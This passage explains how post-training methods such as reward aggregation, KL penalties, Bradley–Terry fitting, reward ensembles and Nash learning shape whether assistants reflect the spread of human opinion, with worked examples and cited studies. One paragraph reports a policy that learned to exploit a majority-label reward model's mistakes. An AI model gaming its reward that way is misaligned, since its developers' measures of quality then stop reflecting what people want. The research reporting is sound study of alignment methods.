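Suppose 60% of a population answers A and 40% answers B, and the starting policy gives the two answers equally often. If the reward is an answer's share of the population and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy's odds of A to B are $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so it gives A about 88% of the time. If the reward is the logarithm of the share and $\beta = 1$, the odds are $e^{\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.4} = 0.6/0.4$, which matches the population's split exactly. The table shows other settings for the same population.

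| Reward | Penalty weight $\beta$ | Starting policy (A/B) | Trained policy (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | none | 50/50 | 100/0 |
| Share | 0.1 | 50/50 | 88/12 |
| Share | 1 | 50/50 | 55/45 |
| Log of share | 0.1 | 50/50 | 98/2 |
| Log of share | 1 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Log of share | 1 | 80/20 | 86/14 |

The 70/30 panel produces the correct 60/40 policy by accident. With the panel's share as the reward and a weight of 1, the policy's odds are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. A developer can't tune the weight to make the policy match every population. With the true shares as rewards, a weight of 0.49 would give 60/40 for this population, but it would turn a 90/10 population into an 84/16 policy.

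The same logarithm appears in ordinary reward models, which learn from comparisons. The usual way of fitting them assumes that the odds of people preferring A to B are $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. If 60% prefer A, the two rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, just as the log shares do. Standard training therefore often begins with a reward that could produce proportional answers, but loses the proportions because the penalty weight is below 1 or the starting policy already favors one answer. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms with no effect on the result, the only penalty that makes the policy match such a reward model is the KL penalty with a weight of 1 and a uniform starting policy.

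That penalty works badly on open-ended text because the uniform distribution it uses then covers every possible string of words, most of which are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a small language model, OPT-1.3B, the model's perplexity (a measure on which natural text scores low) was about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. They fixed this by applying the penalty only to responses that resemble natural language. This brought the policies of two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did. The policies still did not closely match those preferences, and both models are now old.

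### Approval shares and answer shares

The derivation requires shares that add up to 100%. But in the running example, panel members say whether each reply is acceptable, and one person can accept several. Suppose 90% of the panel approve of reply A and 80% approve of reply B. These shares add up to 170%, so no policy can give each reply as often as people approve of it.

A developer might not notice the problem, because the training would still run. With the log of approval as the reward and a weight of 1, the odds of A over B are 0.9/0.8, so the trained policy gives A 53% of the time and B 47%. This split doesn't measure the panel's opinion, though it looks as if it does. At least 70% of the members approve of both replies, and their approval doesn't show which one they would give. If all members would give only a reply they approve of, the share giving A could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

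The panel therefore has to answer a different question, such as "Which of these replies would you give?" The wording still matters, because a member who thinks basic income would help the economy might want an assistant to lay out both sides, as one CoVal participant did. Asking members for their own opinion yields a policy that imitates the public. That policy may have little in common with one that follows the public's wishes for assistants, which requires asking how the assistant should reply.

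When there are three or more replies, comparisons between pairs also aren't enough to determine what share of members would put each reply first. In the earlier example of twelve members ranking three answers about basic income, the answer without a conclusion beat each of the others head to head, but only three members put it first. A policy that matched first choices would therefore give that answer a quarter of the time.

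### What post-training does to the spread of answers

A policy that always gives the most popular answer would often misrepresent the public. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and found that no option had more than 60% support in 56.8% of question-country pairs. In these cases, a language model given only the question put too much probability on one option.

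In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced where the narrowing happens during post-training, which is everything developers do to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses and measured how much they differed in meaning.

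| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early drop in the Think line to its training examples, which came from only two other models. This matters for a developer who plans to restore balance with a panel-based reward, because the reward reweights the starting policy's probabilities. If supervised fine-tuning has left a policy that gives A 98% of the time, the log-share reward with a weight of 1 moves it to about 99%, further from the 60% target.

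Post-training sometimes reduces variety mainly by removing mistakes. On one set of coding problems, less than a tenth of the drop in diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct solutions. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved far fewer math problems than Think. Counting only correct answers is impossible on contested questions, which have no list of correct answers. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes value-laden and controversial conversations, yet its responses still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. Their measures show that responses became more alike, but not which opinions disappeared.

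In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the training favored one end. Early in the first pass through the training data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They did the same on questions about work and family, topics absent from training. Training on a one-sided signal is an extreme test, since a real developer mixes many aims, but it shows that a model can learn a general leaning from narrow examples.

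A model's answers can also become more alike because each one covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked two versions of Llama 2 the same 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, sampling five responses to each. The base model mostly said yes or no. The chat version shifted strongly toward presenting both sides, and did so consistently. Counting how often the five responses disagree would show a loss of diversity, even though a user who asks once learns about more views than from the base model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the finding about contradictions in the Think line suggests that newer models don't all follow this pattern.

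### Setting the proportions separately from the reward

The log-share method uses the reward to express both how good a response is and how often its viewpoint should appear, so a badly written argument for A and a well written one would both be scored on A's popularity. Dierking and colleagues instead assign every response to a viewpoint and add a second penalty, with its own weight $\gamma$, for differences between the viewpoints' frequencies and a target that the developer chooses. The target could be the answer shares from a simulated panel, while the reward measures something else, such as clarity.

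Let $p_0(s)$ be how often viewpoint $s$ would appear under ordinary training and $q(s)$ the target. The best policy then expresses $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\beta + \gamma}$$

and leaves the mix of responses within each viewpoint unchanged. Suppose ordinary training with $\beta = 0.1$ gives 88/12 and the target is 60/40. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the result is 77/23, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 64/36. If the developer then reduces $\beta$ toward zero to get more out of the reward, viewpoint B keeps a positive share as long as $\gamma$ stays fixed. With $\gamma = 0.1$ that share is about 8%, whereas ordinary training would eliminate B.

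Estimating how often each viewpoint appears for a single prompt would need many sampled responses. Dierking and colleagues instead have a language model rate the stance of each response and compare the pooled ratings from all relevant prompts with the target. They consider this the more natural goal, since it doesn't require a model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. It is also a weaker goal, because a model that always gives A on six questions and B on four others meets a pooled target of 60/40, even if the public prefers B on the six and A on the four. Such a model is not distributionally pluralistic under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, which applies to each prompt. In a preliminary trial with two settings, the method moved stances on one dimension toward the target, but on another dimension the reward pushed the model to one side.

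Developers can also fine-tune the assistant itself on survey distributions, as they would a predictor, but the side effects are hard to foresee. A small model that Jo trained to match the spread of answers on the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities.

### One reward function for each viewpoint

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of weighted reward functions instead of a single one, with a separate policy for each function. To answer in proportion, the system picks a policy at random according to the weights and returns its response.

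For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the fraction of people who prefer $y_1$, and let $\hat{p}$ be the total weight $\alpha_j$ of the reward functions $r_j$ that score it higher:

$$\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\left[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\right]$$

An ensemble of weighted reward functions is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if the average of $(\hat{p} - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses is at most $\varepsilon$. Here $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer the first response to the second, and $\hat{p}$ is the total weight of the reward functions that prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then reward functions with about 60% of the weight should also prefer A.

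With a single reward function, a light penalty (a small $\beta$) eliminates the minority answer, but an ensemble can preserve it. Each policy in the ensemble almost always gives its own favorite answer, and choosing a policy at random produces the answers in proportion to the weights of the reward functions. Suppose reward functions with 60% of the weight score A one point higher than B, the rest score B one point higher than A, and every policy starts at 50/50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ensemble's answers split 60/40 between A and B. With $\beta = 1$, each policy gives its favorite only 73% of the time, so the split is 55/45.

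Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can be small. If $k$ people are drawn at random and their preferences are weighted equally, the fraction who prefer $y_1$ has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So some ensemble of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the population. For a typical error of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), 25 functions are enough, and for 20 points, 7 are.

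The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, because the developer never sees anyone's complete preferences. Another theorem shows that no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and even when the exact fraction of people who prefer one response to the other is known for every pair. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so a practical method has to settle for an approximation.

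Even a perfect ensemble would not reveal who holds which views. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. An ensemble built from the first population would never give B, and one built from the second would give B half the time, yet both are perfectly calibrated to the same comparisons. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that fits the comparisons. For distributional pluralism with three or more answers, developers would also have to collect rankings or first choices.

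Their training method builds the ensemble one function at a time. Each new reward model learns from the errors of the previous ones, and the method then readjusts all the weights. They tested it on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, although in one dataset the annotators were other models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had smaller calibration errors than any single function that always picks a winner could have, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison is easy to win, because a function that always picks a winner is at least 40 points off on a pair that splits annotators 60/40. A model trained to predict the shares doesn't have that limitation, and the result doesn't show that an ensemble matches them better than such a model. The ensemble does add a set of distinct policies to deploy. Its functions ranked responses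 to new prompts differently, though they differed least on summaries of Reddit posts.

Some functions in an ensemble might represent views that most people find abhorrent. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is of little use where people are deeply divided. In the most contested of their datasets, only 63% of annotators sided with the majority on average, so even the best function disagrees with a randomly chosen person at least 37% of the time. Three times that rate is more than 100%, so a rule that removed functions for disagreeing three times as often as the best one would remove none.

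### Whether an assistant should answer in proportion

Proportional answers make most sense when the model stands in for a population. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as testing survey questions and simulating social systems, where a model that always gave the majority answer would be useless. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether customers divide 90/10 or 20/80. One randomly chosen answer wouldn't show the split, but asking the model for the fractions would. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that a chat model's stated fractions were also more accurate than its sampled answers.

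If millions of people ask an assistant about basic income and all hear answer A, the assistant may shift public opinion toward A, whereas proportional answers would expose users to views in roughly the existing balance. Halpern and colleagues make a similar case for stories, images and recommendations, where sampling from several policies stops everyone from getting the same few results. But the balance exists only across users. Someone who asks about basic income once gets one side, chosen at random, with no sign that another side exists. This is a serious defect in political advice, though it hardly matters for a story.

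The objection is stronger when some answers do harm. Sorensen and colleagues note that a proportional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. In the earlier case of a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued, eleven of twelve panel members approved of the assistant's refusal. If the twelfth would have helped, a proportional assistant would help one time in twelve, and a manager who asked twelve times would have a 65% chance of getting help. Refusing protects people only if the assistant does it reliably. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could first exclude unacceptable answers and apply the proportions to the rest, but someone would have to decide what to exclude on a basis other than how common each answer is.

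Randomness is also a problem in itself when users or auditors need to know what a model will do, since two people with the same problem may get opposite advice. The developer of a general assistant also has no obvious population to copy. The split among American adults may be reversed in another country, and for most open-ended requests nobody has measured how people would respond. Halpern and colleagues also oppose mirroring the population on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They warn, though, that neutral wording can hide a bias and that too many refusals make an assistant useless.

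Presenting several views in one reply avoids leaving it to chance which view a user sees. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, meaning those with some evidence or substantial public support. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time. Presenting several views risks false balance, where a fringe view appears to be on a par with a common one. One remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose is to state how much support each view has. For example, a model could reply that about 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, and give the reasons for each. Every user would then reliably get the simulated panel's prediction.

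Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to answer in this way. Their reward is mainly the fraction of viewpoints on a reference list that a response covers, plus a bonus for viewpoints that don't repeat one another. Each viewpoint in the response can match only one on the list, so a vague statement can't earn credit more than once. On an automated test of coverage, a model with three billion parameters averaged 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when its prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. A language model produced the reference viewpoints and people then reviewed them, so the score measures agreement with that list more than coverage of what a population believes. The reward also counts a view held by 2% of people as much as one held by 60%, which is the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues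 worry about.

A model can also be *steerably pluralistic*, meaning that it faithfully answers from a perspective someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of economics. This suits users who say which perspective they want, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should tell everyone else. Developers must also decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality encourages stereotypes.

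Steering depends on the model still being able to express the views that training disfavored. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the models could at first argue either side when instructed, but lost much of that ability as one-sided training continued. Usually they could also no longer identify which of two answers matched the disfavored view. A little extra training on that identification task alone raised both abilities in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the model largely kept its trained default. The identification and steering prompts used similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

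## How disagreement enters the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a developer using a simulated panel has to combine its predicted verdicts. Suppose 80% of a population approve of a response and 20% find it unacceptable. The response could earn a reward of 1 because most people approve, 0.8 because that is the share who do, or 0 because too many object.

### Six rules and what they require

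The table lists six ways to combine verdicts or ratings. In the fourth, $\mu$ is the average rating, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses.

| Rule | Reward | What the simulated panel must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority outcome | 1 if more than half approve, otherwise 0 | The majority outcome |
| Share | The fraction who approve | The share |
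| Average rating | The mean on a graded scale | The mean rating |
| Average minus spread | $\mu - \lambda\sigma$ | The mean and the standard deviation |
| Low quantile | For example, the lowest rating that at least 10% of people give or go below | The lower end of the opinion distribution |
| Lowest group | The smallest of the groups' averages | A share or mean for each group |

Predictions for each individual would provide everything in the right-hand column, but no rule strictly requires them if the developer chooses the groups in advance.

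Suppose 80% of a population belongs to one group and 20% to another, and the policy has produced two responses, X and Y.

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 75% | 55% |
| Approval in the smaller group | 10% | 65% |
| Majority reward | 1 | 1 |
| Share reward | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62 | 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.57 |
| Lowest-group reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |

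The majority reward scores the two responses equally, the share reward favors X, and the lowest-group reward favors Y. A tie can be reasonable if the panel's job is to decide what is allowed, since both responses have passed and the developer can choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy. The share reward adds the same amount for each person who approves, so X wins even though nine in ten members of the smaller group reject it.

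A low quantile works poorly with yes-or-no verdicts because it effectively requires a very large supermajority. The 10% quantile is 1 only if more than 90% of people approve, so X and Y both get 0.

### Penalties for spread

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement might seem to protect the smaller group from response X. With yes-or-no verdicts it can't, because the standard deviation depends only on the share $s$:

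$$\text{reward} = s - \lambda\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

When the approval share is above one half, increasing it raises the first term and shrinks the second, so the more popular of two majority-approved responses gets the higher reward whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, X gets 0.13 and Y gets 0.07. The penalty doesn't reflect that most of the smaller group opposes X.

When less than half the panel approves of a response, the penalty can rank it below a response with even less approval. With $\lambda = 1$, a response that nobody approves of gets a reward of 0, while one that 40% approve of gets −0.09. Training would then push the policy toward the response that everyone rejects, because unanimous rejection incurs no penalty.

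A penalty on the spread between group averages does distinguish X from Y. The standard deviation of the two averages, weighted by group size, is 0.26 for X and 0.04 for Y, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.23 puts Y ahead. But computing this penalty requires a prediction for each group.

On graded scales, the spread of ratings adds information to the average. Suppose nine of twelve panel members rate a response 5 and three rate it 1, while another response gets six 4s and six 3s. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty reverses the order, scoring the responses 2.3 and 3.0. A 10% quantile also reverses it, scoring them 1 and 3. A developer might want this result if the harm done by a reply that a quarter of people find unacceptable outweighs the others' enthusiasm for it.

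However, the penalty can also lower the reward when some members raise their ratings. If six members rate a response 5 and six rate it 3, its average is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With $\lambda = 1.5$, its reward is 2.5, lower than the 3 it would get if all twelve members rated it 3. A low quantile avoids this problem because raising a member's rating can never lower the quantile, but it doesn't measure how satisfied the members above the cutoff are.

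*DARC* (2026) penalizes or limits disagreement when choosing among responses a model has already drafted. It reports less disagreement and fewer very poor outcomes, with competitive average quality. A penalty used during training may be harder to tune. *RVPO* (2026) found that performance on medical questions rose and fell irregularly as the weight of a variance penalty increased, though with only one training run per setting. That penalty applied to variance between objectives, such as clinical accuracy and correct structure, so the result doesn't show how a penalty on human disagreement would behave.

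### The lowest group

The argument for the lowest-group rule is that under a share reward, a minority can lose every case, however strongly its members object. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that training on one averaged objective systematically served minority preference groups worse. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

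This rule can leave everyone else much worse off. If 95% of a group making up 80% of the population and 40% of the smaller group approve of one response, while 42% and 41% approve of another, the rule picks the second. Approval rises by one percentage point in the smaller group but falls from 84% to about 42% overall. The rule also gives a group with 2% of the population as much protection as one with 40%, so the choice of groups is very important. It may not protect a small group well either, since *SharedRep-RLHF* found that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for the minority as its share of the population fell. A smaller minority provides fewer judgments for learning its preferences.

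The lowest-group rule also has a mathematical problem when the data consist of comparisons. People's choices between two responses reveal only the difference in how much they value them, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged. Suppose the first group's rewards for X and Y are 2 and 1, and the second group's are 0 and 1. The lowest-group rule picks Y. If we add 5 to the second group's rewards, the rule picks X, though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that under weak conditions only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same ranking whatever constant is added to each person's rewards. They see the plain average as the natural choice, because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

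The objection doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts on single responses, since an approval rate of 10% means the same thing in every group. A developer who wants to protect the lowest group should therefore ask whether each response is acceptable rather than rely on comparisons alone.

### Bradley–Terry training and the Borda count

Most reward models nevertheless learn from comparisons between two responses. The assumption in the previous section about how rewards determine people's choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. Written as a probability, it is

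$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The model assumes that everyone chooses according to the same rewards. When people want different things, the fitted rewards have to be a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this compromise ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule, described earlier, gives a response one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to score each response independently.

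Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that for every response $y$

$$\underset{z}{\text{average}}\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} = \underset{z}{\text{average}}\; P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ ranges over the responses used for comparison and $P(y \succ z)$ is the fraction of people who prefer $y$. The right side is $y$'s Borda score, its average success against the other responses. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

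Suppose three of five voters rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by majority, but B has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the percentages of voters who prefer each option to each other option gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of voters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. More data won't correct the error, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all the percentages.

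B is a defensible choice because no voter ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this broad acceptability as the main attraction of the Borda count, while the usual criticism is that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries: a third of users strongly want long ones, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Long and short summaries give users the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda score, though only narrowly, since they win 50.3% of comparisons with either of the other lengths.

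The result also depends on which responses the developer collects. B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. If C made up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, A would have the higher score. Adding near-copies of an answer can therefore change the rewards even when people's opinions stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight in the loss to responses that resemble many others, though the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

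Shirali and colleagues found both problems in a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four answers as competing responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the Borda count chose the next answer up the scale, which was each group's second or third choice. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons was enough to produce a different Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues selected this question as an illustration but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

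Strategic voters can also exploit the Borda count. If A's three supporters falsely ranked B last, the points would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a reward model have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

Real reward models have to score responses that weren't in their training data, so the theorem's assumption that each reward can be set independently doesn't hold for them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The model may get that pair wrong in order to fit many other comparisons. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), reweighting the loss can restore agreement with both unanimous and majority preferences.

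### Majority labels or shares

When several people judge the same pair, the developer can train the reward model on the majority's choice or on the fraction who made it. Which target the developer uses can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that taking majorities first replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. In the five-voter example, A ranks first under majority labels because it wins both of its head-to-head contests, but B ranks first under fractions.

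Supporters of majority labels can argue that A should win because most people prefer it to each alternative. Taking the majority also filters out some careless answers. Fractions preserve the size of the majority, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) considers them especially natural when the right label depends on people's experiences. Developers don't have to calculate the fractions, because drawing one person's vote at random each time gives the same training target on average, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) notes.

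In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label by training reward models on datasets whose annotators disagreed. They tested the models on RewardBench and PPE-P, two collections of response pairs. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

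| Training data and test | Accuracy, fractions | Accuracy, majority | Brier, fractions | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Fractions did better on both measures in three of the four comparisons. They helped most clearly with the probabilities, as Cheng and colleagues' theory would suggest, since majority labels make a model overconfident.

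The two kinds of reward model were about equally good at picking the best of several finished responses, but the difference between them grew when Fang and colleagues used them to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse because it learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Both the policy and the reward models were small. Another reward model, used as the measure of true quality, gave each response a single score for everybody, so the test couldn't show which policy served dissenters better.

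Annotator agreement can also indicate how large the gap between two responses' rewards should be. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement to measure preference strength. Its reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than a model trained with the standard Bradley–Terry method, and it needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match that model's final score. However, agreement is an imperfect measure of strength because a hundred people can all very slightly prefer the same response.

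### Strong preferences that comparisons miss

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this matters a great deal. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which makes its replies slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

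Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when a reply mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the assistant should mention it. If the minority gained only 2 points, the average student would lose 0.4 and the assistant should leave it out. In both cases, 80% of students prefer the reply without the grant, so the comparisons are identical and no method of analyzing them could give the right answer both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always rank responses by their average benefit.

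Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do give the right ranking under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average benefit have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about something like the reply's tone.

Average benefit is a debatable goal. It requires measuring different people's gains on a common scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the earlier case of the manager who wants to avoid hiring women, a few users who stand to gain a lot shouldn't outweigh everyone else.

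Asking a simulated panel whether each reply is acceptable may recover some of what comparisons miss. Well-off students would probably accept a reply that mentions the grant, even if they would rather it didn't, while low-income students might reject one that leaves it out. Approval would then be 100% for the reply that mentions the grant and 80% for the one that doesn't, so a reward based on the share of panelists who approve would favor mentioning it. But this works only if the minority's loss is large enough to change their verdict and the majority's is not.

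When annotators split evenly between two replies, they may be strongly divided, but they may also all find both replies fine and be choosing at random. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that earlier research had left open what an aggregated label measures when several responses are acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a second comparison from each person can be enough to distinguish such populations if their preferences have a simple structure. This requires the developer to record which comparisons came from the same person, information that pooled datasets often lack.

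The strength of preferences also matters when a developer has to choose which kind of request to answer better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies, each of which gives the better answer to one of two prompts. Comparisons show which answer is better on each prompt but not which improvement matters more, so they can't determine the better policy. The paper proves that data on how much people would pay for the better answer can determine it.

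### How much welfare pooled training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 could leave people with half the average utility they might have had.

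In their model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own. If two responses differ in utility by $d$, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, so a larger $\beta$ means more reliable choices. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the previous section.) When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

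$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are many possible responses. Standard preference training, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, has a distortion of at most $D^2$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking the better response when utilities are 1 and 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
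| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the worst case worse because mistakes help show how strong a preference is. People often pick the response they like less when their preference is slight, but rarely when it is strong. If nobody made mistakes, their choices wouldn't show whether a preference was slight or strong.

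The worst case resembles the Pell Grant example. Suppose 20% of people get utility 1 from one special response and 0 from every other, while 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. With $\beta = 5$, the minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time, so the special response wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also win about half of theirs. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but the comparison data don't distinguish it from them.

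Standard training can do much worse when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a popular response that the policy can hardly ever give. To fit those comparisons well, the reward model misranks the two responses that the policy can give. The example depends on people comparing responses very different from those the policy tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared responses match the policy's own, so collecting comparisons of the policy's own responses is a sensible precaution.

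*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the exponential loss and achieves the lowest possible distortion, $D$, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, without using a single reward. In the five-voter example it always gives A, which beats both alternatives. The distortion guarantee applies to the population as a whole but doesn't extend to each group within it.

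Losses on real ratings can be much smaller than these limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained learning methods on one simulated comparison from each person in the training set, then measured the result for six overlapping groups, such as people with children. They also tried their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups.

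| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 |
| Their method, same mix for everyone | 1.25 |
| Four coffees equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Their method, mix depends on groups | 1.08 |

The comparisons in this test contained no mistakes, so the theory set no limit on the possible losses. The best mix for the worst-off group would still have given it only 28% more utility than Nash learning did. But training one mix for everyone left that group worse off than no training. Both methods raised average satisfaction while lowering it for several groups.

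Brodkey and colleagues' method suits an assistant that knows which groups a user belongs to and is allowed to tailor its answers to them. It doesn't help a developer who must set one default for everyone. A second study used AI-generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion fell from 1.36 with Nash learning to 1.07 with the group-based method. Giving all six answers equally often did badly this time, at 1.74, partly because two of them were wrong.

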